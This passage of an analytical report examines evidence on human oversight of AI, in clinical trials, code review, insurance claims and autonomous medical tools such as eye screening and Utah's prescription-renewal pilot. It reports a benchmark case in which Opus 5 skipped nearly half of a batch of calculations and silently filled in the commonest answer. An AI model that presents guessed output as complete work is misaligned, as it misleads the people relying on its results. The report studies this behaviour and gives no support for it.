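AI clearly helped people, but on average the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger, did better than the two together. Creative tasks, such as writing text or making images, were the exception. The gain on those tasks came from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant.

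One experiment in the set shows why relative skill matters. Similar participants worked on two tasks with an AI system that was right 73% of the time on each. People scored 55% alone at spotting fake hotel reviews and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI by itself, so they must have rejected more of its right answers than they corrected wrong ones. At identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

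This counts against the claim about 2030, because organisations will want to hand work to AI where it is already better than their staff, and in those cases adding a person tended to make the results worse. But in over 95% of the systems in these experiments, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Under the claim, people would see only the cases that the system or a rule sent them, and they might be better than the AI on those cases even if they were worse on average. Only three of the experiments divided a task in advance, with the AI doing some parts and people the others. Their combined result was positive but far too uncertain to show whether dividing tasks this way helps.

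The same researchers have since built a version that updates itself and covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents search for papers, screen them and extract the data. The October 2026 run covered 420 papers and had similar results. People and AI together beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results also measured the AI alone. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, and the agents may have misread some studies.

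The similar result is still informative because the two analyses share few papers, and the AI systems in the second were much more general. Better AI has apparently not made people better at knowing when to overrule it. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI also did better when they divided the work. This is a correlation, and those experiments may have differed in other ways.

### Doctors working with a language model

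*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial with 50 American doctors, found an especially large gap between GPT-4's performance and that of the doctors using it. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal reference sources, and the rest had only the normal sources. Graders who did not know each doctor's group scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final choice and the next steps.

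The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was two percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

However, the doctors had to put their own questions to the chatbot rather than review a finished decision, and 29 of the 50 had never used one or used one less than once a month. The researchers had refined their prompt through several rounds. So the gap reflects skill in asking questions as well as in judging the answers. Some doctors may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test any of these explanations.

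Goh and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-4 should diagnose patients without a doctor. Clinicians had already selected and summarised the information in each case, which is a large part of the work with a real patient. GPT-4 is also several generations old. Newer models may give better answers, but we can't infer from that alone whether doctors will recognise the bad ones.

Later trials are somewhat more favourable:

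- *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reviews a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Help from GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.2, but they took about two minutes longer per case.
- In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, the benefit depended heavily on how the model presented its advice. A standard answer raised accuracy by 5 points and a list of possible diagnoses by 2.5, and either gain could be due to chance.

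Doctors in that trial may have improved partly because they spent an extra two minutes thinking about each case. An employer who sees AI as a way to save time may not give them that time.

### Whether reviewers keep their skills

Reviewers learned to recognise errors by doing the work themselves. If AI does most of that work for years, they may catch fewer errors even if their workload stays reasonable. Two studies of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, have tested whether skill fades, and their results conflict.

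Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps, which was used in some examinations but not others. They compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

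The drop is surprising because the 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and three months seems a short time to lose such a skill. They may instead have changed how they looked at the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, mentions a separate study of recorded examinations in which people's eyes moved less across the image when an AI tool was marking polyps.

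The Polish study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. Patients in the later period were slightly younger and more often male. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for both, but Zhou thinks the patients probably differed in other ways. She also points out that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects how many growths they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

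In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a different AI tool. They counted the colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
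| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group became significantly worse afterwards. The Norwegian trial is the better test because its researchers planned the three phases in advance and adjusted for more differences between patients. But it had few doctors, and two of the inexperienced ones did fewer than 20 examinations each in the last phase. Its results for experienced doctors are also compatible with a modest decline. Skill loss is therefore a reasonable worry for the years to 2030 but not an established effect. The doctors in both studies still performed every examination themselves, so they got much more practice than a reviewer who only approves an agent's work.

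### When AI produces more than people can review

The experiments so far gave each person a manageable number of cases. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened when the number grew quickly at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told his engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before it joins the main code. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

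The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. By then, total volume had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
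| With an automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

People were reviewing more pull requests in total. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later. If the percentages in the table apply to those totals, the number with a human review rose from 89 to about 211, while the number without one rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Almost all the extra reviews were approvals without comment, which doubled.

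A silent approval does not prove carelessness, because the reviewer may have read the code carefully. Part of the shift was also deliberate, since late in the period the company began sending some code changes through AI review and automatic approval. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were no less likely to get a human review. They also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to the main code.

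Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught errors that people no longer caught, or the human reviewers may not have been catching many before. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss defects that take longer to appear. The company was unusually keen on AI and gave its staff unlimited access to it, so other employers might see a smaller rise in output and less strain on reviewers.

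Evidence from open-source software is mixed on whether people check AI-assisted work less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests closed without explicit review. AI-assisted changes from people with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was the reverse for work without AI.

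### Insurance claims and symbolic oversight

Volume is a much bigger problem for health insurers than for software companies. Knight says American insurers process over five billion payment claims a year. Spending one minute on each would take more than 40,000 full-time reviewers, and reading a medical file carefully takes far longer. That volume makes her account of batch approvals plausible, even though it comes from a vendor.

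Such a review leaves only a name and a time in a log. According to Knight, most insurers can show that someone looked at a denied claim, but far fewer can reproduce the data, rules and recommendation that the reviewer had at the time. Without those, neither the patient nor an auditor can tell a careful denial from an automatic one.

Abulibdeh and colleagues made a stronger criticism in *The Lancet* on 6 June 2026. According to the article's summary, reproduced in *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026), they argue that human oversight of AI in healthcare works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". They say this is because AI can spread existing inequities on a very large scale, clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning its outputs properly, and a single reviewer cannot detect some kinds of harm.

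If a system wrongly denies claims from one group of patients twice as often as claims from others, a reviewer who sees one claim at a time could judge each one carefully and still miss the pattern. Someone has to compare thousands of decisions to find it. Abulibdeh and colleagues therefore want communities to have the authority to suspend harmful systems, and the organisations that build and use AI to bear more of the liability. They also want clinicians to consider AI output alongside other views in a discussion.

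The article is a Viewpoint, which argues a case and does not report new data. Its claim about constraints on clinicians fits the experiments on automation bias, but whether oversight is only symbolic depends on how many errors reviewers correct.

### How many errors remain

The basic formula for residual error, *e* × (1 − *r* × *c*), assumes that reviewers never do any damage. The hotel-review experiment shows that they can. A fuller version has to count three ways in which a decision can end up wrong:

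- The system makes an error and does not refer it to a person: *e*(1 − *r*).
- The system makes an error and refers it, but the reviewer misses it: *er*(1 − *c*).
- The system is right but refers the decision anyway, and the reviewer overturns it: (1 − *e*)*qf*.

Here *e* is the system's error rate, *r* the share of its errors that it refers, and *c* the catch rate. The new terms are *q*, the share of correct decisions it refers, and *f*, the share of those that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The first two expressions add up to *e*(1 − *rc*), so

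residual error = *e*(1 − *rc*) + (1 − *e*)*qf*

The share of all decisions that need a person is *er* + (1 − *e*)*q*.

A hypothetical system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 of them (5%) wrong. It refers 90% of its errors and 15% of its correct decisions to human reviewers, who catch 70% of the errors they see and wrongly overturn 2% of the correct decisions. People therefore review 450 errors and 1,425 correct decisions, about 19% of the total. They correct 315 errors, miss 135, and never see the other 50. They also wrongly overturn about 29 correct decisions. About 214 decisions are still wrong after review, which lowers the error rate from 5% to 2.1%.

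The catch rate has a large effect on this result:

| Catch rate | Wrong decisions left in 10,000 | Residual error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 124 | 1.2% |
| 70% | 214 | 2.1% |
| 45% | 326 | 3.3% |
| 20% | 439 | 4.4% |
| 0%, with nothing overturned | 500 | 5.0% |

The rows for 45% and 20% are close to the results of the most and least experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. Even a catch rate of 45% removes about a third of the errors. Oversight is purely symbolic only in the last row, where the reviewer approves everything and the system's error rate does not change. People handle the same 1,875 cases in every row, so an organisation cannot tell a good check from a worthless one by counting completed reviews.

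Review reduces the total number of errors only if people correct more than they introduce, which requires

*c* / *f* > (1 − *e*)*q* / (*er*)

The right-hand side is the number of correct decisions in the queue for each wrong one, about 3.2 in the example. The reviewers easily meet the condition, because they are 35 times as likely to correct a wrong decision as to overturn a right one.

The condition becomes harder to meet as the system improves. If its error rate fell to 0.5% and nothing else changed, the queue would contain 33 correct decisions for every wrong one. The system alone would make 50 errors in 10,000 decisions, and people would review more than 1,500 cases to bring that down to about 48. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that people add least where the AI is better than they are. The review might still be worthwhile if the errors people catch are much more serious than the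 ones they introduce. A better system might also refer fewer correct decisions.

People may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. In an experiment published in 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Someone reviewing AI work that is almost all correct is in a similar position.

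### Ways to raise the catch rate

Planting errors addresses the problem of rarity and also measures the catch rate. Airport software already adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage and then tells screeners whether they spotted them. An insurer could slip 100 wrong recommendations into its reviewers' queues. If the reviewers caught 70, the true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 60% and 78%. The planted errors have to resemble the system's real mistakes, and someone has to make sure none reaches a patient. The method may also work less well on long files than on luggage, because reviewers have to understand an argument rather than just spot an object.

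Asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the machine's answer should reduce automation bias more directly. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people making decisions about the nutritional content of meals. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. As a group, these designs reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so staff may look for ways around them.

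Explanations take fewer resources, but the evidence that they help is inconsistent. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that they had no significant effect on the combined performance of people and AI. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more over their unaided results when the AI explained its answers, although this too is only a correlation. An explanation can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Training may be more promising. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from a language model if they are also trained to use AI. The copilot study itself found signs of overreliance on its diagnostic tool.

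The evidence that giving each reviewer fewer cases would solve the volume problem is mostly indirect. At the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after their load doubled. Halving the load might therefore restore the earlier share of thorough reviews without increasing their number. To get more thorough reviews, the company would probably have to set aside time for review or set targets for its depth, as He and colleagues recommend.

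These remedies use up some of the time that AI saves. In the example with a 5% error rate, people see 19% of the decisions. If they judged each of those cases before seeing the system's answer, and each took as long as an average case, they would still be doing almost a fifth of the original work.

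## Independent work in healthcare

Hospitals already let AI agents finish some administrative jobs alone. In clinical work, AI mostly advises and a person decides. The two partial exceptions are narrow. A test for diabetic eye disease has given results without a doctor since 2018, and a pilot in Utah is meant to renew prescriptions automatically, although doctors were still checking every renewal after seven months.

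| Step on the patient's path | What the AI does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | Cancels, reschedules and confirms appointments | The agent, at some hospitals |
| Breast screening | Scores each scan, which sets how many radiologists read it | Radiologists |
| Primary care visit | Checks the clinician's notes and warns of possible errors | The clinician |
| Diabetic eye screening | Reads the images and gives the result | The machine |
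| Repeat prescription | Questions the patient, then recommends renewal or refers the case | A doctor, for now |

The eye test is older than ChatGPT and is used to answer a single question. So far, AI systems' independence in medicine has depended less on their general ability than on whether people can define a decision narrowly and measure how often the system gets it right.

### Booking, records and supplies

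At Intermountain Health, which is based in Salt Lake City and runs 33 hospitals, agents in the call centre cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments. Becker's Hospital Review also describes an Intermountain agent that sorts every incoming IT problem and sends it to the right team. It handled more than 150,000 problems in five months and saved an estimated 20,000 hours of staff time. If both figures cover the same period, the agent saved about eight minutes per problem, which makes this a short task repeated many times.

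Other Intermountain agents compare doctors' notes with each insurer's requirements, and the company credits them with a 50% improvement in the outcome of denied claims. A separate AI service has answered about 35,000 questions from employees without anyone opening a case, which Intermountain equates to the work of 40 full-time staff. These figures are the hospital system's own estimates, and they cover volume and savings but not how often an agent gave an employee the wrong answer or sent a problem to the wrong team.

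Hospital executives are much more cautious about clinical work. Eric Shelley of Northwestern Medicine, an 11-hospital system in Chicago, told Becker's that agents had done well in administration, documentation and coding, where his organisation can accept some mistakes. He said the tolerance for error in high-stakes clinical work is "essentially zero". Jane Moran of Mass General Brigham said her organisation had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents because governance, security and monitoring had to come first.

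A standard of zero errors is hard to defend for long, because no clinician meets it. Comparing an agent's errors with those in current care would be fairer, but many hospitals would have to start measuring the latter. In the meantime, the caution is still reasonable, because a faulty agent can make the same mistake in 33 hospitals on the same day, whereas a tired doctor's mistakes are limited to her own patients.

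On this reasoning, most reordering of supplies belongs with administrative work, because a late box of gloves is only a nuisance. For dialysis fluid, however, the agent would have to call someone when stock fell to a set level.

### Multi-step work with patient data

*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, is the broadest recent test of agents on clinical data. It tests six agents on 75 tasks in nine categories, using real patient records and images, some altered for the test. An agent might get a patient's series of chest X-rays and a report with errors, and have to write a corrected report. Agents receive few instructions and must decide for themselves which files to open and which tools to use.

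Each task is pass or fail. To pass a CT task, an agent has to label every abnormality on the list correctly for that scan. Claude Opus 5.5 passed the most tasks, 43 of 75 (57.3%). GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 38 each, and the previous Opus model, Opus 5, passed 24. An earlier version of the benchmark had 54 tasks, so its scores are not comparable with these.

The averages conceal very large differences between kinds of work. The best results below come from different agents.

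| Task | Best result |
|---|---|
| Building models that predict medical events or survival | 11 of 11 |
| Answering questions from patient records | 6 of 6 |
| Selecting tumour areas in images of tissue | 9 of 10 |
| Finding planted errors in a hospital database | 4 of 8 |
| Identifying abnormalities in CT scans | 3 of 10 |
| Answering questions about MRI scans | 2 of 10 |

Agents do well when they can write a program to get the answer, but badly when they have to recognise a subtle change in a three-dimensional scan, or search more than 800,000 rows of data for errors without knowing what they look like. The second weakness matters for records because an agent that finds most of the mistakes in a database will return a file that looks clean but still contains errors.

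Opus 5 failed one test in a way that would be especially dangerous in unattended use. Given 51 questions about patient records in a single task, it skipped 24 of the calculations and filled in whatever response was most common in the examples. It got 27 of the 51 right. A hospital would have received a complete set of plausible answers with no sign that nearly half were guesses. When the researchers split the same questions into five smaller tasks, Opus 5 got 48 right. The newer Opus 5.5 answered all 51 correctly both ways.

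Each agent in the benchmark had only one attempt per task, so the results don't show how consistent the agents are. With only 75 tasks, the best agent's true success rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 68%. Liu and colleagues scored agents against reference labels, rules and existing statistical models rather than against clinicians doing the same tasks, so the 57% score doesn't show whether an agent is better or worse than a doctor. No task involves talking to a patient or carrying out a treatment.

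### Diagnosis from written cases

AI systems do far better when someone has already described the patient in writing. A study published at the end of April 2026 compared OpenAI's o1 models, from 2024, with physicians on six clinical reasoning tasks, including evaluating new emergency-room patients and planning how to manage a case. TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical* reports that the models outperformed the physicians across the tasks.

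Thomas Buckley, co-first author of the study, called the models' performance "pretty astronomical" but said AI is still very far from reproducing all of a physician's reasoning. A doctor may need to examine the patient or look at medical images, and some of this remains hard or impossible for AI. David Liebovitz of Northwestern said AI cannot yet pick up on tone of voice or body language.

As in the trial by Goh and colleagues, a written case also leaves out the work of deciding what to write down. If a patient mentions chest pain only when the doctor asks about his job, the pain is in the case because the doctor asked. Models newer than o1 would presumably score higher on the six tasks, but that would not show that they can do this work.

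Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, doubts that a single model can reach a physician's level, but he thinks several models coordinated by software could emulate a physician within two or three years. Buckley concluded that researchers should now run clinical trials. Two large trials of different tools already have results.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned more than 100,000 women in Sweden's public screening programme to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, AI software scored each scan from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also see the software's findings,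 as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains.

This is a mild form of referral. The software decides which scans get a second reading, but it never clears a woman by itself. If one scan in ten scores 10 and is read twice, 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, a cut of 45%. The measured reduction in reading workload was 44%.

An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, summarises the later results. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard arm, without a significant rise in false positives. Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the panel takes as a sign of real benefit rather than of finding harmless growths. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, the rates were 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000, and *Augmentation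 or erosion?* notes that this difference was not quite statistically significant.

Screening can find more cancers without improving, since some of them might never have caused harm. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. The group screened with AI had 12% fewer. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no worse on this measure, and it did, but the reduction itself could be due to chance. It will take much longer to establish whether fewer women die.

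The scoring rule could remove the second reader from cases that need one. In a Norwegian study of two versions of the software, only about 45% of interval cancers had received a score of 10 at the earlier screening. Under the MASAI rule, a single radiologist would have read the rest, with a reassuring score on the screen. Many of those cancers may have been invisible at the time, but a second reader would have been most useful for any that were visible.

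The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening found, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. A hospital that updates its software therefore changes which scans are read by two people, even if it keeps the same rule for choosing them.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept two radiologists on every scan and added AI as an independent third reader. The radiologists did not see the AI's results, so it could not bias them, and a high AI score sent a scan to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than conventional reading. However, it does not reduce the number of first readings radiologists must do, and that reduction is a large part of why MASAI's design appeals to a programme short of radiologists.

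### An AI reviewer in Kenyan clinics

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, AI checks the clinicians' work, which is the reverse of the arrangement in the claim about 2030. Most of the staff are clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and an internship and often see patients without a doctor. As they fill in a patient's record, a tool called AI Consult checks it in the background. It shows green if it finds no problems, yellow for advice that the clinician may ignore, and red for a warning that the clinician must open before going on.

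Michigan Public (2026) describes how a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She said she would have missed it on any other day and credited the tool that double-checks her work. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

The first large study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), had encouraging results. It compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI tool. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used.

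In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts, which occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other.

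The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The mix of clinics differed greatly between the two groups, with one clinic, Zimmerman, supplying 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other. The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the adjusted result is compatible with a worthwhile benefit or with none. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool was safe and that any benefit is probably modest. The tool cost about four US cents per patient.

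Experts also rated 2,000 of the trial's records and found better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes in the AI group. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) puts this result in its headline. There are two plausible reasons why patients in that group were not clearly healthier. First, most patients had infections, and only about one in 50 had a treatment failure with or without AI, so there was little to improve. Second, the raters judged the written record, and a tool that comments on it as the clinician types will improve the writing even where it doesn't change the care. The same objection applies to the error rates in the earlier study.

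A review of 1,000 red alerts provides the most relevant evidence on human oversight. Experts considered 92% of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57%, and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's decision about how far to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases.

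Clinicians may have had reasons that weren't in the record, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test. Even so, the experts thought that the clinicians at Penda, who had the final say, usually gave good advice too little weight, which is a different problem from automation bias. An arrangement that leaves critical decisions to people has to deal with both errors, and fixing one, for example by encouraging clinicians to question the machine, can make the other worse.

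Korom and colleagues did find one sign that clinicians learn from such a tool. The share of visits in the AI group that began with a red result fell from 45% to 35% during the study. So people might be more likely to keep their skills if a machine checks their work than if it does the work for them.

### Eye screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, often without early symptoms, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which does this check without a specialist. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months.

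The FDA permits the software only for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy, the eye damage it looks for. The agency excluded people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, people who have had certain eye treatments, and pregnant women. The software does not look for other eye diseases, such as glaucoma, or choose a treatment.

In a trial published in 2018, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested the system on 900 people at ten primary care sites. Experts at a separate reading centre judged the same eyes from more detailed images. The software detected 87.2% of the patients with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. It gave a result for 96.1% of patients. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system, so it was important that an outside centre judged the images.

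Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients and 100 of them have the disease. At those rates, the software refers 87 of the 100, along with about 84 healthy people. A specialist sees all 171 and can correct the unnecessary referrals. The other 13 patients with the disease are told to return in a year and could lose their sight, because no person reviews the negative results.

This is acceptable mainly because many people with diabetes skip the visit to a specialist. A test that catches 87% of cases at a routine appointment may find more disease than a perfect examination that half the patients never attend. The disease also usually progresses slowly enough that the next yearly test can catch some of the cases the last one missed. These reasons don't apply to chest pain, for example.

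The maker, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the system's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has argued since 2019 that developers of autonomous systems should do both, because they are best placed to control the risk. A clinic that used the test on a type of patient the FDA had excluded would probably still be liable for that choice.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

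Utah's pilot goes further, because its AI system has to question a patient and weigh the answers. The company Doctronic runs it under a "regulatory sandbox", which lets the state suspend some of its rules for a limited time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the word "draft" in the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025.

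The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The list of about 190 permitted drugs leaves out warfarin, lithium and digoxin, which need close monitoring. But it includes flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and blood thinners such as apixaban, so not every drug on it is low-risk.

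A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the medicine label or bottle. The system looks up the latest prescription in a national pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests, and applies clinical guidelines to the answers. If it finds no problems, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy.

Three kinds of event send the case to a doctor:

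- The system finds conflicting information, such as a newer prescription with a different dose, or judges that the case is too complex or that the drug may be causing problems.
- The patient asks for a doctor, which they can do at any point.
- The pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI system, has concerns.

The first rule depends on what the patient reports. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the state should require access to patients' full health records. Without those records, the system may miss a conflict if a patient forgets to mention a recent kidney problem.

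Under the agreement, human review becomes lighter in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The article also describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, which would be much weaker than the full review in the agreement.

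The state has published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information, after which 97% of the recommended renewals had approval from at least one doctor. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor. Doctors judged 69% of these referrals appropriate and the rest too cautious.

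For every 1,000 requests, this means 720 recommended renewals. The first doctor questioned about 65 of these, and neither doctor accepted about 22. Another 87 or so requests went to a doctor unnecessarily. In a later phase, the 22 renewals would have gone straight to a pharmacy. They are not necessarily dangerous, since the doctors may only have wanted another question answered.

The 97% agreement rate is also inflated. A second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. A second doctor would probably have questioned some of the accepted renewals too. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has started an independent review.

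Doctronic has cited a higher figure, 99.2%, for how often its AI's treatment plan matched a clinician's. That figure comes from the company's own study of 500 urgent-care visits, not from renewals. In the same study, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, updated about three months into the pilot, reports no serious incidents. When the AI and a doctor disagreed, the risk was at most "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, though the state considers harm to ordinary users unlikely.

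The numbers are too small to settle the matter. By the rule of thumb used for other rare failures, 250 patients without a harmful renewal would show only that the true rate is probably below 1.2%. After the second phase, still with no harmful renewals, the limit would be about 0.24%. In the third phase, too few renewals are checked to find rare errors quickly. If one renewal in 1,000 were harmful and the system handled 2,000 a month, a 10% sample would include a harmful one about every five months.

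Liability falls mainly on the company. Doctronic is responsible for monitoring the system and must protect the state against claims, and patients can still sue it. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the company has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. The state has also agreed not to discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal. This is fair to a clinician who never saw the case, but it means the name on the prescription no longer identifies a person who made the decision.

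Doctors' main objection is that a refill request can be an opportunity to notice that a patient is getting worse. The American College of Physicians (ACP) makes this argument and opposes letting AI approve renewals without a physician's review at the time. Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board had learned of the pilot only after it began. The five specialists who oversee the pilot include no doctors, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

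Doctronic replies that clinicians already renew many prescriptions without speaking to the patient, and that its system asks more questions than they do. If so, the system should be compared with a hurried approval, not a careful consultation. The pilot has not yet made that comparison. It also has no robust evidence of benefits, such as fewer patients running out of medicine, because the state scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

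The legal basis is also temporary. The agreement lasts 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more. AI systems will be renewing prescriptions in Utah in 2030 only if the state changes its law or keeps making new agreements, and if the FDA does not intervene. So far the agency has treated the programme as outside its remit.

### Follow-up

HonorHealth, a health system in Arizona, uses AI agents for follow-up after patients leave the hospital and for tests before surgery. Its chief transformation officer told Becker's that patients had accepted the agents surprisingly well and that staff could care for more people, but HonorHealth had not yet extended them beyond the first departments to use them. At Northwestern, Liebovitz and his colleagues are exploring AI that looks for gaps in care, such as results from another hospital that nobody has discussed with the patient. He also suggests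 that AI could check in with people who have chronic diseases and identify who needs an earlier appointment.

Sending a reminder or asking a set list of questions is routine work that an agent can do at any hour. Deciding that a patient does not need to be seen is critical, and an agent can make that decision without any clinician knowing there was one to make. This happens if someone with heart failure mentions being "a bit short of breath" and the agent books the usual appointment in six weeks.

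Researchers have only begun to test this kind of work. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) has an agent talk with a simulated patient who has a realistic health record, and lets the agent manage appointments and prescriptions. It scores the agent on task completion, clinical safety and how urgently it treats the problem. *PatientAgentBench* reports finding no earlier benchmark that combined all of these features. A hospital that wants agents to follow up with patients independently would need such results for its own patients, including how often the agent reassures people it should have referred.

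## Independent work in logistics

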